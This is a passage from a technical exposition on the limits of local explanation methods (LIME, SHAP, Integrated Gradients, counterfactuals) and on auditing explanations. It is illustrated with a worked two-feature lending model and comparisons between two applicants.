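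Results for polynomials follow the same pattern. Slopes are uninformative if f may be a polynomial of any degree, but informative if the reader knows limits on the degree and the coefficients. The lender's formula has degree two. With two features, such a formula has six coefficients, and a's output and slopes give only three equations for them. So a reader who knew the degree would learn something from the explanation, but still couldn't work out b's output.

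### Weak and strong counterfactuals

A weak counterfactual reveals the decision at one more input. If a class of functions is flexible enough to match any labels at n inputs, having to match one more makes no difference. This argument underlies Proposition 18, which covers continuous functions, differentiable functions and trees of any depth.

For less flexible classes, the additional input does use up some of the freedom. A tree of depth 3 sorts inputs into at most eight groups. Matching the output at x uses one group and matching the counterfactual uses another, which leaves six for the random labels instead of seven. Proposition 19 uses this to prove that weak counterfactuals are informative for trees of limited depth. It also covers models with bounded slopes, if the explanation gives the counterfactual's output and not only the decision. The lender's slopes never exceed 8.6 points per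 unit of distance within the population. A reader who knows this and sees that b's output of 4 is half a point above the threshold can conclude that the lender approves everyone within 0.058 units of b.

A strong counterfactual guarantees that the model makes the same decision everywhere in a ball around x, so it is informative even when the reader knows almost nothing about the model (Proposition 20). If a random input falls inside that ball and the coin flip gives it the opposite label, no function consistent with the counterfactual can match that label.

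However, the reduction in complexity may be tiny. If the lender's outputs are rescaled to run from −1 to 1, with the approval threshold at 0, and every continuous function is possible, the set of functions scores 1 before the explanation. The ball around a contains about 0.9 percent of the population, and half of the random inputs that land there get a label that no remaining function can match, so the score falls to about 0.995. The explanation counts as informative, even though b lies far outside the ball and could still have any output.

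### Objections to the result

Whether an explanation is informative depends on the class of functions the model could belong to. Real lenders don't use arbitrary differentiable functions or infinitely deep trees, so a reader who knows the model's type and size might be able to bound its curvature and then learn something from its slopes. But an applicant usually doesn't know the model's type or size. Günther and colleagues argue that unless the developer asserts that the model is simple or the explanation is locally stable, the applicant can't deduce anything tangible from the explanation. They find it hard to imagine that current local explanations could be adequate for regulation or other high-risk uses.

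This conclusion seems somewhat too strong, because the definition counts only the functions that an explanation rules out. Someone who thinks a spike of radius 0.01 is possible but very unlikely in a model trained on thousands of loans could reasonably take a's slopes as evidence about applicants close to a, even though they can't rule anything out. The theorem shows that they can't be certain, and that their confidence comes from their beliefs about the model.

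Günther and colleagues represent LIME by the model's raw slopes, which is a fair approximation for narrow neighbourhoods. They expect many of their results to hold for slopes averaged over a small region. But LIME's default neighbourhood is wide, and a tiny alteration around x would hardly affect LIME's coefficients, so the proof doesn't carry over as it stands.

A spike elsewhere in the neighbourhood can serve the same purpose. Suppose LIME explains a with Gaussian samples that spread by one unit in each direction. Adding a spike of radius 0.1 at b lowers b's output from 4 to −10. With unlimited samples, a's slope for u would change from 2 to 1.9995. This change is about a hundredth of the random variation between runs with 5,000 samples. LIME's coefficients contain information about averages over the neighbourhood, and an alteration that covered much of it would change them, but they don't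 determine the output for any one person. Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP, which also averages over large parts of the input space, is uninformative for trees of any depth.

Amoukou and Brunel (2025), in *Regional Explanations*, found that neither LIME nor local Shapley values reliably detect the features that matter locally, even with exact computation and independent features. LIME's difficulties therefore don't all come from having too few samples or correlated features.

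The definition also doesn't measure how much information an explanation contains. Günther and colleagues acknowledge this and give the example of models whose slopes change by at most β per unit of distance. The slopes reveal everything when β = 0, because the model is linear, and nothing as β grows without limit, but the theory doesn't identify a value in between at which explanations stop being useful in practice. Bounding β doesn't necessarily make a model simple, since other researchers have built accurate image classifiers with low curvature.

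Suppose a reader comparing a and b knows that slopes never exceed 8.6 and change by at most 2.41 per unit of distance. From a's output alone, they can conclude that b's output is between −24 and 30. If an explanation also gives them a's slopes, the range narrows to between about −2 and 22. That is less than half as wide, but it still includes the approval threshold of 3.5, so the reader can't predict the decision for b.

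A more basic objection is that a local explanation is only supposed to account for one decision, not for the rest of f. Günther and colleagues reply that all the practical algorithms compute their explanations by probing f at other inputs. How f behaves at those inputs influences the explanation, so the explanation necessarily restricts how f can behave there. Günther and colleagues also want to judge algorithms rather than single explanations, which they think requires looking at how explanations of different inputs relate to each other.

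This reply justifies their measure, but it doesn't show that LIME's users were entitled to information about other inputs. Someone asking only the local question could accept the objection and be content with a's slopes. But even they will want to know what happens after a small but real change, which the slopes at a point don't determine without a bound on curvature. When the task is to compare a with b, anyone who raises the objection has already granted the main point, because b is another input.

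### Explanations that come with a region

In *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026), Günther, Szabados and colleagues, members of the same group, propose a practical remedy along the lines of Proposition 9. Providers would attach a card to each explanation, stating in plain language where the explanation holds and what the reader can and can't conclude from it.

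Günther and colleagues begin with assumptions that an applicant is likely to read into a counterfactual, though the counterfactual alone supports none of them. In their example, a bank rejects a 32-year-old with an income of $50,000 and an account balance of $4,000, and suggests raising the balance to $14,000. The applicant plans to save the money over two years. She assumes that a balance above $14,000 would also be enough (monotonicity) and that the advice will still hold when she is 34 (stability of the counterfactual). She may also assume that the bank would give similar applicants the same advice (stability around the input).

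Their sample card is for a decision tree trained on a German credit dataset. It advises a rejected applicant to open a savings account and put 100 Deutschmarks in it. According to the card, this advice remains valid with larger savings, as long as the applicant doesn't open a checking account, but changes in other features, such as their job, could change the decision. The card also states that the model rejects similar applicants for the same reason, and that the same advice applies to them, if they are under 26.5, have no checking account and have less than 100 marks in savings.

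This last statement guarantees that one person's explanation also holds for certain others. It requires a box of feature ranges around x in which the model rejects everyone but would approve each of them after the suggested change. Suppose the suggestion for the lender's applicant a is to raise u by 0.5. One suitable box runs from 0.90 to 1.21 in u and from −0.1 to 0.1 in v, and everyone in it, about one applicant in 290, can use a's explanation.

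Applicant b can't be in this box, because everyone in it is rejected. A card may also describe a box around a's counterfactual in which everyone is approved, but b can't be in that box either. A box containing both the counterfactual at (1.5, 0) and b at (4, 1) would also contain an applicant at (4, 0), whom the lender rejects. A card can therefore help applicant a compare themselves with similar rejected applicants, but it doesn't explain the difference between a and b.

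The provider also has to establish that the statements on the card are true. This is fairly easy for a single decision tree, because its cuts define the regions. A provider who can only query the model at sampled points would have evidence for a region but no proof. Recipients have to trust the provider unless they can check the statements.

### Checking explanations from outside

In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg study whether outsiders can check that explanations match a model's decisions. They imagine a company that uses a model to screen job applications and wants its hiring to look fair. Because the company controls both the model and the explanation software, it could issue explanations that have little to do with its decisions. The applicants might try to detect this by pooling everything they have received.

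In the formal version, an auditor has a random sample of n people. For each person, the auditor sees the decision and its explanation, which consists of a region R and a surrogate g, but can't query the model for anyone else. An explanation's local loss is the share of people in R for whom g gives the wrong decision. The auditor chooses a threshold γ and tries to estimate the proportion of all explanations whose local loss is at least γ.

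The sample can reveal a bad explanation of one person only if it includes other people inside that person's region. How many it includes depends on the local mass, the share of the population inside the region. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg call the smallest local mass of any explanation λ, and prove two bounds on the number of people the auditor needs.

The upper bound comes from an auditor who splits the sample in two and uses the second part to check the explanations in the first. Apart from constants and logarithms, it is enough to have

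n ≈ 1/ε₂² + 1/(λγ²ε₁²),

where ε₁ and ε₂ are the errors the auditor is willing to tolerate in the threshold and in the final estimate. If the regions are small, halving their mass roughly doubles the number of people needed.

According to the lower bound, no auditor can do much better in general. For any auditing procedure, there is a model and an explanation method for which the procedure gives an inaccurate estimate at least a third of the time, if the sample contains no more than

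n = c₀/(ε · λ^(1 − c₁ε))

people. Here ε is the larger of the two tolerances and c₀ and c₁ are constants. This holds even when every explanation is as simple as possible, with a box for R and a single decision for everyone in it. One might hope to combine many rough estimates from regions that contain only a few people each. To block this, the proof constructs models for which seeing fewer than a certain number of people in a region reveals nothing about whether its explanation is accurate.

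The bounds matter because regions in high-dimensional data tend to be nearly empty. With 20 independent features, a region that covers half of the population in each feature contains only about one person in a million.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg also construct an example in which some explanations must either fit the model poorly or cover almost no one. The population is spread evenly over three concentric spheres, and the model gives one label to the inner and outer spheres and another to the middle one. Each explanation consists of a ball and a linear surrogate for the model inside it. For a point on the outer sphere, a large ball includes too much of the curved boundary for a linear function to follow, while a small ball contains hardly anyone. They prove that with d features, either the local loss is at least 1/6 or the local mass is at most 3^(1−d), which for 20 features is less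 than a billionth of the population.

The example is artificial, and the spacing of the spheres depends on the number of features. Features in real data are often strongly related, which can put more people into a small region. For images, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg argue that an explanation's surrogate is so specific to one picture that it would hardly work for any other natural picture. Their argument is plausible, but it isn't a measurement of local mass. They expect Anchors to do better on tables with few features, since it is designed to find large regions.

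The lower bound is also a worst case. It shows that no procedure can guarantee to catch every dishonest company with a small sample, though some might still be caught. It doesn't apply to an auditor who can query the model freely, because such an auditor could generate as many test points inside a region as necessary and query b directly. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg believe that reliable auditing will require a third party with more access of this kind. They add that passing the audit wouldn't be enough for trust, since a provider could give accurate explanations that mislead in some other way.

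The same arithmetic applies to comparisons between people on file. If each explanation's region contains one person in a million, then among the ten thousand decisions held by the auditor from the first section, on average about one applicant in a hundred would have anyone else from the file in their region. Almost every comparison between two applicants would therefore use an explanation outside the region it was made for, even if every explanation were perfectly accurate.

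### Surrogates fitted to real people

LIME makes up its samples, so it can always put enough of them into a neighbourhood. Other methods, such as MAPLE and RL-LIM, fit their local surrogates to a fixed set of real examples. This avoids unrealistic combinations of feature values, but a small neighbourhood may contain too few examples to fit a surrogate. Li, Nagarajan and colleagues (2020), in *A Learning Theoretic Perspective on Local Explainability*, asked when surrogates fitted this way will also work for new people.

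Li and colleagues measure success by mirrored neighbourhood fidelity, which is closely related to carrying an explanation from one input to another. The usual measure tests an explained input's surrogate on nearby points, which may be artificial. Li and colleagues instead draw a real person from the population, pick an input close to that person, and test how well that input's surrogate predicts the model's output for the person. Despite its name, the measure is an average squared error, so smaller values are better.

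They prove that this error on new people is at most the error on the m people in the sample plus a term for overfitting. Apart from constants and logarithms, the overfitting term is the complexity of a single surrogate multiplied by ρ, the neighbourhood disjointedness factor. ρ is 1 when all the neighbourhoods are identical, because the method is effectively fitting one surrogate for everyone, and √m when no two overlap, because each surrogate is fitted independently. The complexity of a single surrogate shrinks in proportion to 1/√m, so when no neighbourhoods overlap, the overfitting term doesn't shrink as the sample grows and the bound guarantees nothing.

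Between these extremes, in a simple setting where every neighbourhood contains a share q of the population, ρ is 1/√q. Multiplying by 1/√m gives 1/√(qm), where qm is the number of sampled people in a typical neighbourhood. The guarantee therefore improves with the number of real people near each explained input, which is the same quantity that limits the auditor.

The table shows the results of applying this to 1,000 of the lender's applicants, with balls of different sizes as neighbourhoods. The last column gives the typical error of the best possible plane in predicting the model's output for an applicant in the ball.

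| Radius of the ball | Applicants inside, out of 1,000 | ρ | Typical error in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 | 24 | 0.003 |
| 0.5 | 44 | 4.8 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 175 | 2.4 | 0.32 |

With a radius of 0.1, the best plane would be almost perfect, but this sample has too few people in the ball to find it, since determining a plane takes at least three. With a radius of 1, there are plenty of people, but the best plane is less accurate. At both radii, b is outside a's ball, and widening the ball to reach b would increase the typical error to more than 3 points.

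Li and colleagues tested the trade-off on public regression datasets and found that the gap between the error on new people and the error on the sample shrank as the neighbourhoods grew. They also found that ρ could grow more slowly than √m without a significant increase in the error, so on those datasets some neighbourhoods were wide enough to contain many people and narrow enough for a simple surrogate to fit. They recommend wider neighbourhoods to anyone who wants to guarantee the quality of explanations fitted to a limited sample.

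## Methods that take both inputs and divide up the output difference

If a neighbourhood of the lender's applicant a, at (1, 0), is wide enough to contain applicant b, at (4, 1), it is too wide for a simple surrogate to stay accurate. Some attribution methods avoid this problem by taking both inputs and dividing the actual difference between their outputs, here 4 − 3 = 1 point, among the features. These methods have to examine the model between a and b, which LIME doesn't do even when it receives both inputs.

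### Running LIME on a pair

One could define a function that takes two applicants, x and y, and returns f(y) − f(x), and then run LIME on it at the pair (a, b). The input is now a list of four numbers. LIME varies all four at random and fits a linear function to the results. With Gaussian samples centred on the pair, the coefficients are:

| | a's u | a's v | b's u | b's v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
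| Coefficient | −2 | −1 | −3 | 4 |

These are the slopes at a, with their signs reversed because the function subtracts a's output, and the slopes at b. Explaining a and b separately would give the same information. LIME queries the model only on altered versions of a and b, so unless the samples spread very widely, it doesn't test what the model does with b's u and a's v together.

In *Analogies and Feature Attributions for Model Agnostic Explanation of Similarity Learners*, Ramamurthy, Dhurandhar and colleagues (2022) describe a related limit for models that measure the distance between two inputs, such as two sentences. LIME gives each input its own linear term but has no terms that combine the two, such as the squared difference in a feature. The researchers fit a quadratic formula instead. For two sentences that differ only in whether a man plays a harp or a keyboard, their formula attributes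 the distance to those two words. It also subtracts an amount for the substitution, presumably because both are instruments.

Adding terms that multiply a feature of x by a feature of y wouldn't help in the lender example. The function f(y) − f(x) contains no such products, so their coefficients would all be zero. The explanation lacks queries to the model at points between the two applicants, and a more flexible surrogate doesn't add any.

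### Shapley values with a as the baseline

To explain b's output with a as the baseline, the Shapley method starts with a's file and replaces its values with b's, one feature at a time. The change in output at each step is the credit for the feature just replaced. A feature's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders.

In symbols, let F(S) be the model's output for an applicant who has b's values for the features in the set S and a's values for the others. With n features in total, the share of feature i is

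φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ F(S ∪ {i}) − F(S) ],

where the sum runs over all sets S that don't contain i. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, call this method Baseline Shapley.

The lender's model has two features and so two orders:

| Order | Output at each step | Credit to u | Credit to v |
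|---|---|---|---|
| u first | 3, then 0, then 4 | −3 | +4 |
| v first | 3, then 4, then 4 | 0 | +1 |
| Average | | −1.5 | +2.5 |

The shares add up to +1, which equals f(b) − f(a). This property is called completeness, and it holds for any model because the intermediate outputs cancel within each order. By contrast, multiplying a's slopes by the feature differences gave a total of +7.

According to this split, b's output is higher because its v is higher, while its higher u lowers the output. Swapping a and b reverses the signs of the contributions.

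The same procedure can explain the decision instead of the output, with approval counted as 1 and rejection as 0. The lender rejects a and the mixed applicant at (4, 0), but approves b and the mixed applicant at (1, 1). In both orders, the decision changes when v does, so v gets a share of 1 and u gets 0. For someone who wants to know why the lender approved b but not a, this is a better answer than the split of the output.

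Four queries are enough here, but the number doubles with each additional feature that differs between the two inputs. Ten differences need 1,024 queries and thirty need more than a billion, so in practice software estimates the values from a sample of the mixed inputs.

### Integrated Gradients

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced Integrated Gradients, which moves from the baseline to the explained input in a straight line, changing all the features together. It averages each feature's slope along the line and multiplies the average by the difference in that feature:

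IG(i) = (bᵢ − aᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (a + t(b − a)) dt.

At a fraction t of the way from a to b, the slope of u is 2 − 5t and the slope of v is 1 + 3t. Their averages are −0.5 and 2.5. Multiplying these by the differences in u and v, which are 3 and 1, gives −1.5 for u and +2.5 for v, the same split as before.

Averaging the slopes at only the two inputs fails to give the correct output difference for functions such as 0.5x − sin(2x), but Integrated Gradients gives it because it uses the slopes along the whole path between them.

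*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) derives completeness from the fundamental theorem of line integrals, under which adding up a function's rate of change along a path gives its total change. This requires the gradient to exist along the path, and in neural networks it may not. For example, the function max(u, v) has no gradient anywhere on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1). Sundararajan and Najmi note that integrated gradients doesn't apply to tree ensembles, because their output changes only in jumps.

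To see why the two methods agree for the lender, write the output in terms of the differences from a, h in u and k in v:

3 + 2h + k − h² + hk.

With h = 3 and k = 1, the terms in h alone contribute −3, the term in k alone contributes +1, and the product hk contributes +3. Both methods credit each feature with its own terms and divide hk equally. But for a term such as h²k, Shapley values still divide it equally, while Integrated Gradients gives two thirds to h and one third to k.

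They also use different parts of the input space. Shapley values use the corners of the box between a and b, and Integrated Gradients uses the diagonal from a to b. If a narrow dip lowered the output at (4, 0) from 0 to −10, the Shapley split would become −6.5 and +7.5, but Integrated Gradients would still give −1.5 and +2.5.

*Unified Shapley Framework to Explain Prediction Drift* (2021) lists the formal properties of Integrated Gradients and Baseline Shapley. Both give zero to a feature the model doesn't use and treat interchangeable features alike. Baseline Shapley also guarantees that if the output never falls as a feature rises, its share never falls as it rises. Integrated Gradients guarantees proportional shares when the output depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero. For (u + v)³ at (1, 2), where the output is 27, Integrated Gradients gives 9 and 18, and Baseline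 Shapley gives 10 and 17. Both are valid, so the choice depends on which guarantee the user needs.

### What the split depends on

Completeness fixes the total but leaves many ways to divide it. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) states that a method meeting completeness and three other standard requirements must follow a path from the baseline to the input, or take a weighted average over several paths. The straight line is the only single path that always treats features symmetrically, but an average of paths can do so too. Shapley values are such an average, over paths that change one feature at a time, so the requirements don't determine which method to use.

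For the lender, the choice of path affects the sizes of the shares more than their direction. Along any path from a to b on which neither feature ever decreases, u's share is between −3 and 0 and v's is between +1 and +4. So b's higher u didn't help it on any such path, but we can't tell how much it hurt. Reporting these ranges would be more informative than reporting only the averages. In other models, a feature's share may change sign depending on the order in which the features are changed.

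*A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) points out that when a path doubles back, completeness no longer guarantees any credit to the only feature that differs. Compare a with the applicant at (1, 1), who differs only in v and has an output of 4. Suppose the path lowers u to 0, raises v to 1 and then restores u. The output falls from 3 to 0, stays at 0 and then rises to 4. The whole one-point increase is credited to u, which is the same for both applicants, and none to v. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) notes that replacing the straight line with another path preserves the standard properties, except possibly symmetry.

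Another problem is that mixed inputs may not resemble any real case. The lender's population includes people near (4, 0) and (1, 1), so the outputs there describe plausible applicants. But comparing a studio flat with a five-bedroom house would require a predicted price for a five-bedroom house the size of a studio. The training data can't show what such a house is worth, yet the prediction affects the split. Integrated Gradients has the same problem with photographs, since the midpoint between two photographs looks like a double exposure.

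### Why the split doesn't predict small changes

With b as the baseline, a's shares are +1.5 for u and −2.5 for v, so a's lower u raises its output relative to b's. But at a, a small increase in u also raises the output, by 2 points per unit. Both statements are correct, and an applicant who took the positive share as a reason not to raise u would be mistaking a comparison with b for the effect of a small change at a.

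Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this confusion can't be repaired by reading the attributions more cleverly. They consider someone who has an attribution for an input x and wants to know how the output responds when one feature moves by at most δ. This person has two hypotheses, for example that the output rises with the feature and that it falls. A test is any rule that turns the attribution into a probability of rejecting the first hypothesis. Two numbers measure its quality:

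- Specificity is the lowest probability of keeping the first hypothesis, across all the models for which it is true.
- Sensitivity is the lowest probability of rejecting it, across all the models for which the second hypothesis is true.

If someone ignores the attribution and rejects the first hypothesis with a fixed probability, their specificity and sensitivity add up to 1. Bilodeau and colleagues call this random guessing. For a perfect test, the sum is 2.

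Their theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear. Linear here means that if the model adds up separate functions of the features, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. For all such methods, specificity and sensitivity add up to at most 1 under two assumptions:

- The feature can take values more than δ away from its value at x, and the baseline gives some weight to values there. If the baseline is a single input, it must itself lie outside the interval.
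- The possible models include ones that follow either hypothesis near x and consist of straight pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition, but linear models don't.

We can see how the proof works by constructing two alternatives to the lender's model. Each adds 2.5v to a function of u made of straight pieces:

| | Slope at u = 1 | Value at u = 1 | Value at u = 1.5 | Value at u = 4 |
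|---|---|---|---|---|
| First function of u | +2 | 3 | 4 | 1.5 |
| Second function of u | −2 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |

Both models output 3 for a and 4 for b, as the lender's model does. By linearity and completeness, u's share for a must be 3 − 1.5 = 1.5 in both, and v's must be −2.5. The attributions are identical, but raising u slightly helps a in the first model and hurts a in the second, so no test that uses only the attributions can tell the models apart. The general proof uses the same construction for any input and any attribution, adjusting the straight pieces far from x until the total is correct.

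The theorem applies to advice about which way to change a feature, and to checks on whether a model responds to a feature at all. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials in which researchers concluded from near-zero Shapley values that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the measured risk. The values alone couldn't support that conclusion, though the theorem doesn't show it was false.

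They contrast these methods with plain slopes, which they say can answer the question perfectly if δ is small enough. But their proof chooses δ separately for each model. If δ is fixed in advance, the narrow spikes that Günther and colleagues use would make slopes fail too, unless the reader can bound the curvature.

### How often attributions mislead in practice

A worst-case theorem doesn't show how attributions perform on ordinary models. Bilodeau and colleagues first give an average result for a very simple family, ax^n − x, where a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. At x = 1, the attribution and the slope have different signs for between a quarter and a half of the models. The result requires the average of x^n over the baseline to be between 0.5 and 1, and the proof also assumes the baseline has mean zero.

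They then ran experiments on five tabular and three image datasets. For each dataset, they trained ten neural networks from different random starting points and explained 20 test inputs. To measure how a network responded to a feature, they moved the feature by up to 10 percent of its range in each direction and recorded the outputs. They asked whether increasing the feature raised the output more than decreasing it did, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. They used forty thresholds for the attribution to test how well it predicted each answer.

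SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Neighbourhoods of other sizes, from 1 to 50 percent of the range, gave similar results. Plain slopes, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better than guessing on some tabular tasks, but not all. On images, every method was close to guessing. Bilodeau and colleagues suggest that the networks for tabular data may be simple enough for slopes to be a good guide. The image experiments tested ten individual pixels per image, so they don't show how well the methods identify larger regions.

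As an alternative, they recommend defining the question precisely and querying the model directly. Suppose the output never changes by more than L per unit of the feature, and we want to know whether it ever rises by at least ε within a distance δ. Query n random points in that range and answer yes if any output is higher than the starting value. This test never raises a false alarm, and its sensitivity is

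1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))^n.

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five queries detect a response to one feature with 92 percent probability. For ten features that move together, the fraction 2ε/(Lδ) is raised to the tenth power, and detecting a response with 90 percent probability takes about 22,000 queries. These figures are somewhat optimistic because they are calculated for a response well inside the tested range. If the response occurred only in a corner, the ten-feature test would need about a thousand times as many queries.

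The theorem concerns using the split between a and b to answer a question about small changes near a, and none of this makes the split itself wrong.

### Population and neighbourhood baselines

SHAP usually compares an input with a population instead of with one other input. In the version that most software uses, the result is the average of the single-baseline splits over everyone in the population. Sundararajan and Najmi call this Random Baseline Shapley. The lender's average output is 2, and SHAP divides each applicant's difference from that average:

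| | Total | u | v |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP for a | +1 | +1.75 | −0.75 |
| SHAP for b | +2 | +0.5 | +1.5 |
| SHAP for b minus SHAP for a | +1 | −1.25 | +2.25 |
| Split for b with a as the baseline | +1 | −1.5 | +2.5 |

Subtracting one applicant's SHAP values from the other's gives the correct total, because the population average cancels. This improves on subtracting LIME coefficients, but the division between u and v depends on people outside the comparison. With the same model and applicants, if u and v averaged 1 and 2 in the population, the subtraction would give +1.5 for u and −0.5 for v, so the higher u would appear to have helped b.

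Subtracting SHAP values can also assign a nonzero contribution to a feature that has the same value for both applicants. The applicants at (1, 0) and (2, 0) differ only in u, and their outputs differ by one point, but the subtraction gives +1.25 for u and −0.25 for v.

The conditional version of SHAP averages only over people who match the explained input on the features already in place. This avoids unrealistic combinations, but it can credit features that the model doesn't use. In an example from Sundararajan and Najmi, the model computes y² and doesn't use x. Nearly everyone in the data has x = 1 and y = 1 or 2, and the explained input has x = 5 and y = 5. Matching on either value leaves only that input, so its difference of 22.5 from the average output is split equally between x and y. Sundararajan and Najmi found the same problem in a linear model of diabetes progression that used only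 three of ten features. The conditional version gave non-zero attributions to the seven unused features, while Baseline Shapley gave them zero.

Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the two versions agree only when the features are independent. They propose a ten-item checklist for reporting choices such as the baseline and the path alongside published attributions.

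In *On Locality of Local Explanation Models*, Ghalebikesabi, Ter-Minassian and colleagues (2021) compare the input being explained with its neighbours instead of the whole population. Their method, Neighbourhood SHAP, weights each reference point by its distance from the input. Its values add up to the model's output for the input minus the neighbours' weighted average output. With a very wide neighbourhood, it equals ordinary SHAP.

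The choice of baseline can reverse the sign of a feature's attribution. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues explained a model's prediction of bicycle rentals on an unusually warm day. Temperature raised the prediction relative to the whole population but lowered it relative to a small neighbourhood of similar days. The data are consistent with both results, since temperature and rentals have a correlation of +0.47 overall but −0.08 among days about as warm. In a model of Boston house prices, the share of lower-status residents lowered one home's predicted price relative to the whole population and raised it relative to similar homes.

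Nearby references also make mixed inputs more realistic. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues illustrate this with data on a ring, where mixing two distant points often gives a point off the ring. Classifiers they trained to distinguish real data from mixed inputs did significantly worse when the references came from a small neighbourhood.

SHAP values computed with a neighbourhood baseline are still not slopes. With neighbours spread by 0.25 units in each direction, a and b both get about +0.06 for u and 0 for v. Although v affects both outputs, it gets 0 because neighbours with more v cancel out those with less. As the neighbourhood shrinks, all the values approach zero. Subtracting one applicant's values from the other's gives zero here instead of +1, because a and b no longer have the same baseline. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues advise plotting the values over a range of neighbourhood sizes, which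 needs no further queries to the model.

### Pairwise Shapley Values

Estate agents often price a home by starting from a recent sale of a similar one and adjusting for the differences. In *From Abstract to Actionable*, Xu, Chau and Burden (2025) apply this idea to explanations. They compute Shapley values with one real case as the baseline and call the results Pairwise Shapley Values. They choose the baseline case at random, by a general measure of similarity, or by criteria specific to the field, such as location and size for homes.

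In one example, the home being explained is 430 square feet smaller than the reference home, which lowers its predicted price by $27,000. Its traffic noise is two levels lower, which adds $38,000. A reader can see which difference each amount refers to, whereas a population baseline gives no specific floor area to compare against. A feature with the same value in both homes always gets zero.

Xu and colleagues tested the method on models of house prices, a property of polymers, and drugs against HIV. For 500 pairs of homes, they calculated the credit per square foot of difference in floor area. For the other versions of SHAP, they subtracted one home's values from the other's, as in the lender's table. These averaged $95 to $260 per square foot, with standard deviations of $214 to $270. All three pairwise versions averaged about $190, with standard deviations below $140.

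They say the choice of reference made no significant difference to these distributions, but in their own tests random references differed from the other two kinds with p-values below 0.001. The averages are so close, though, that the difference may not matter in practice.

Pairwise values also had the expected sign more often than the others for floor area, building grade and traffic noise. More similar references generally strengthened the expected relationship. For example, the correlation between the difference in a home's condition and the credit given to condition rose from 0.39 for the least similar pairs to 0.79 for the most similar. This is evidence that the explanations match what people expect of house prices, but not that they are more faithful to the model. The lender's u would fail such a test because more u isn't always better in the model.

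The order of the changes also matters less when the reference is similar. Between a and an applicant at (1.2, 0.1), u's credit is 0.36 or 0.38, depending on the order, but between a and b it is −3 or 0. For close pairs, the split is also close to the one estimated from the slopes at a.

The method took 0.08 seconds per explanation, compared with 1.83 seconds for SHAP with all the training data as the baseline. It was faster because it uses a single reference, and a baseline of all zeros was just as fast. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that unusual cases may have no suitable reference. The method also chooses a reference that makes a helpful comparison, but an applicant who asks about b needs b as the baseline, even if someone else would give a tidier explanation.

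### Contextual Importance and Utility

Främling (2024), in *Contextual Importance and Utility in Python*, argues that showing two separate explanations side by side doesn't make a contrastive explanation. His method varies one feature over its whole range, holds the others fixed, and records the lowest and highest outputs. Two numbers follow:

- Contextual importance is the distance between those two outputs, as a share of the model's full output range.
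- Contextual utility is the position of the actual output between them, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest.

To compare two inputs, Främling takes the explained input's importance for each feature and multiplies it by the difference between the two utilities:

influence = importance × (utility − reference input's utility).

For example, Främling compares two houses with predicted prices of $740,222 and $568,000, after combining related features into groups such as "basement" and "garage". The basement of the more expensive house is rated about 14 percent better, though he wonders what that percentage means for a basement.

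Applied to the lender, whose outputs range from −10 to 9, the method gives:

| | Importance of u | Utility of u | Importance of v | Utility of v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.47 | 0.89 | 0.16 | 0.33 |
| b | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.67 |

Explaining b with a as the reference gives −0.05 for u and +0.21 for v. The signs agree with the Shapley split, but the amounts don't add up to the difference in output. In points, they are −0.9 and +4.0, which total +3.1, while the actual difference is +1. Explaining a with b as the reference gives +0.7 and −1.0 points. So v seems to matter four times as much when b is being explained, because one more unit of v adds four points to the output at b's level of u and only one at a's.

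The method measures how good each applicant's value is, given that applicant's own circumstances. Someone might reasonably want to know that b's u is slightly further from its best level than a's. But accounting for the one-point gap requires a complete method, with the mixed applicants' outputs of 0 and 4 shown beside the result.

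## How input differences go with outputs across many inputs

An exact split of the one-point gap between the lender's applicants a, at (1, 0), and b, at (4, 1), applies only to that pair. An auditor with ten thousand decisions on file wants to know which feature differences usually go with higher outputs. The auditor can draw random pairs of applicants and fit a linear regression of their output differences on their feature differences.

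### Regressing output differences on feature differences

This regression gives the same coefficients as an ordinary regression of outputs on features. Suppose we draw two applicants independently, with outputs f and f′ and feature values u and u′. One applicant's output is unrelated to the other's features, so the cross terms vanish and

Cov(f′ − f, u′ − u) = 2 Cov(f, u), and Var(u′ − u) = 2 Var(u).

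When features are independent, as the lender's are, each slope is a covariance divided by a variance. Both double, so the slope doesn't change. It also stays the same when features are correlated, because every variance and covariance in the calculation doubles.

In the lender's population, both features have a covariance of 1.5 with the output. The variance is 3 for u and 0.75 for v, so the population slopes are 0.5 and 2.

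| | Slope of u | Slope of v |
|---|---|---|
| At a | 2 | 1 |
| At b | −3 | 4 |
| Population | 0.5 | 2 |

The population slopes don't match either applicant's local slopes, and they aren't meant to. Among pairs of applicants with the same v, the applicant with an extra unit of u gets 0.5 points more on average. In many of these pairs, though, that applicant gets fewer points.

The population slopes predict a difference of 3 × 0.5 + 1 × 2 = 3.5 points between a and b, instead of 1. The regression accounts for only 28 percent of the variation in outputs. Its typical error for a random pair is 4.3 points, compared with 5.1 for always guessing that the two outputs are equal.

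Comparing decisions in pairs doesn't add information. Ten thousand decisions make almost 50 million pairs, but regressing the output differences on the input differences across all the pairs gives exactly the same coefficients as an ordinary regression on the decisions. Treating the pairs as independent observations would make the margins of error far too small.

### Association and use by the model

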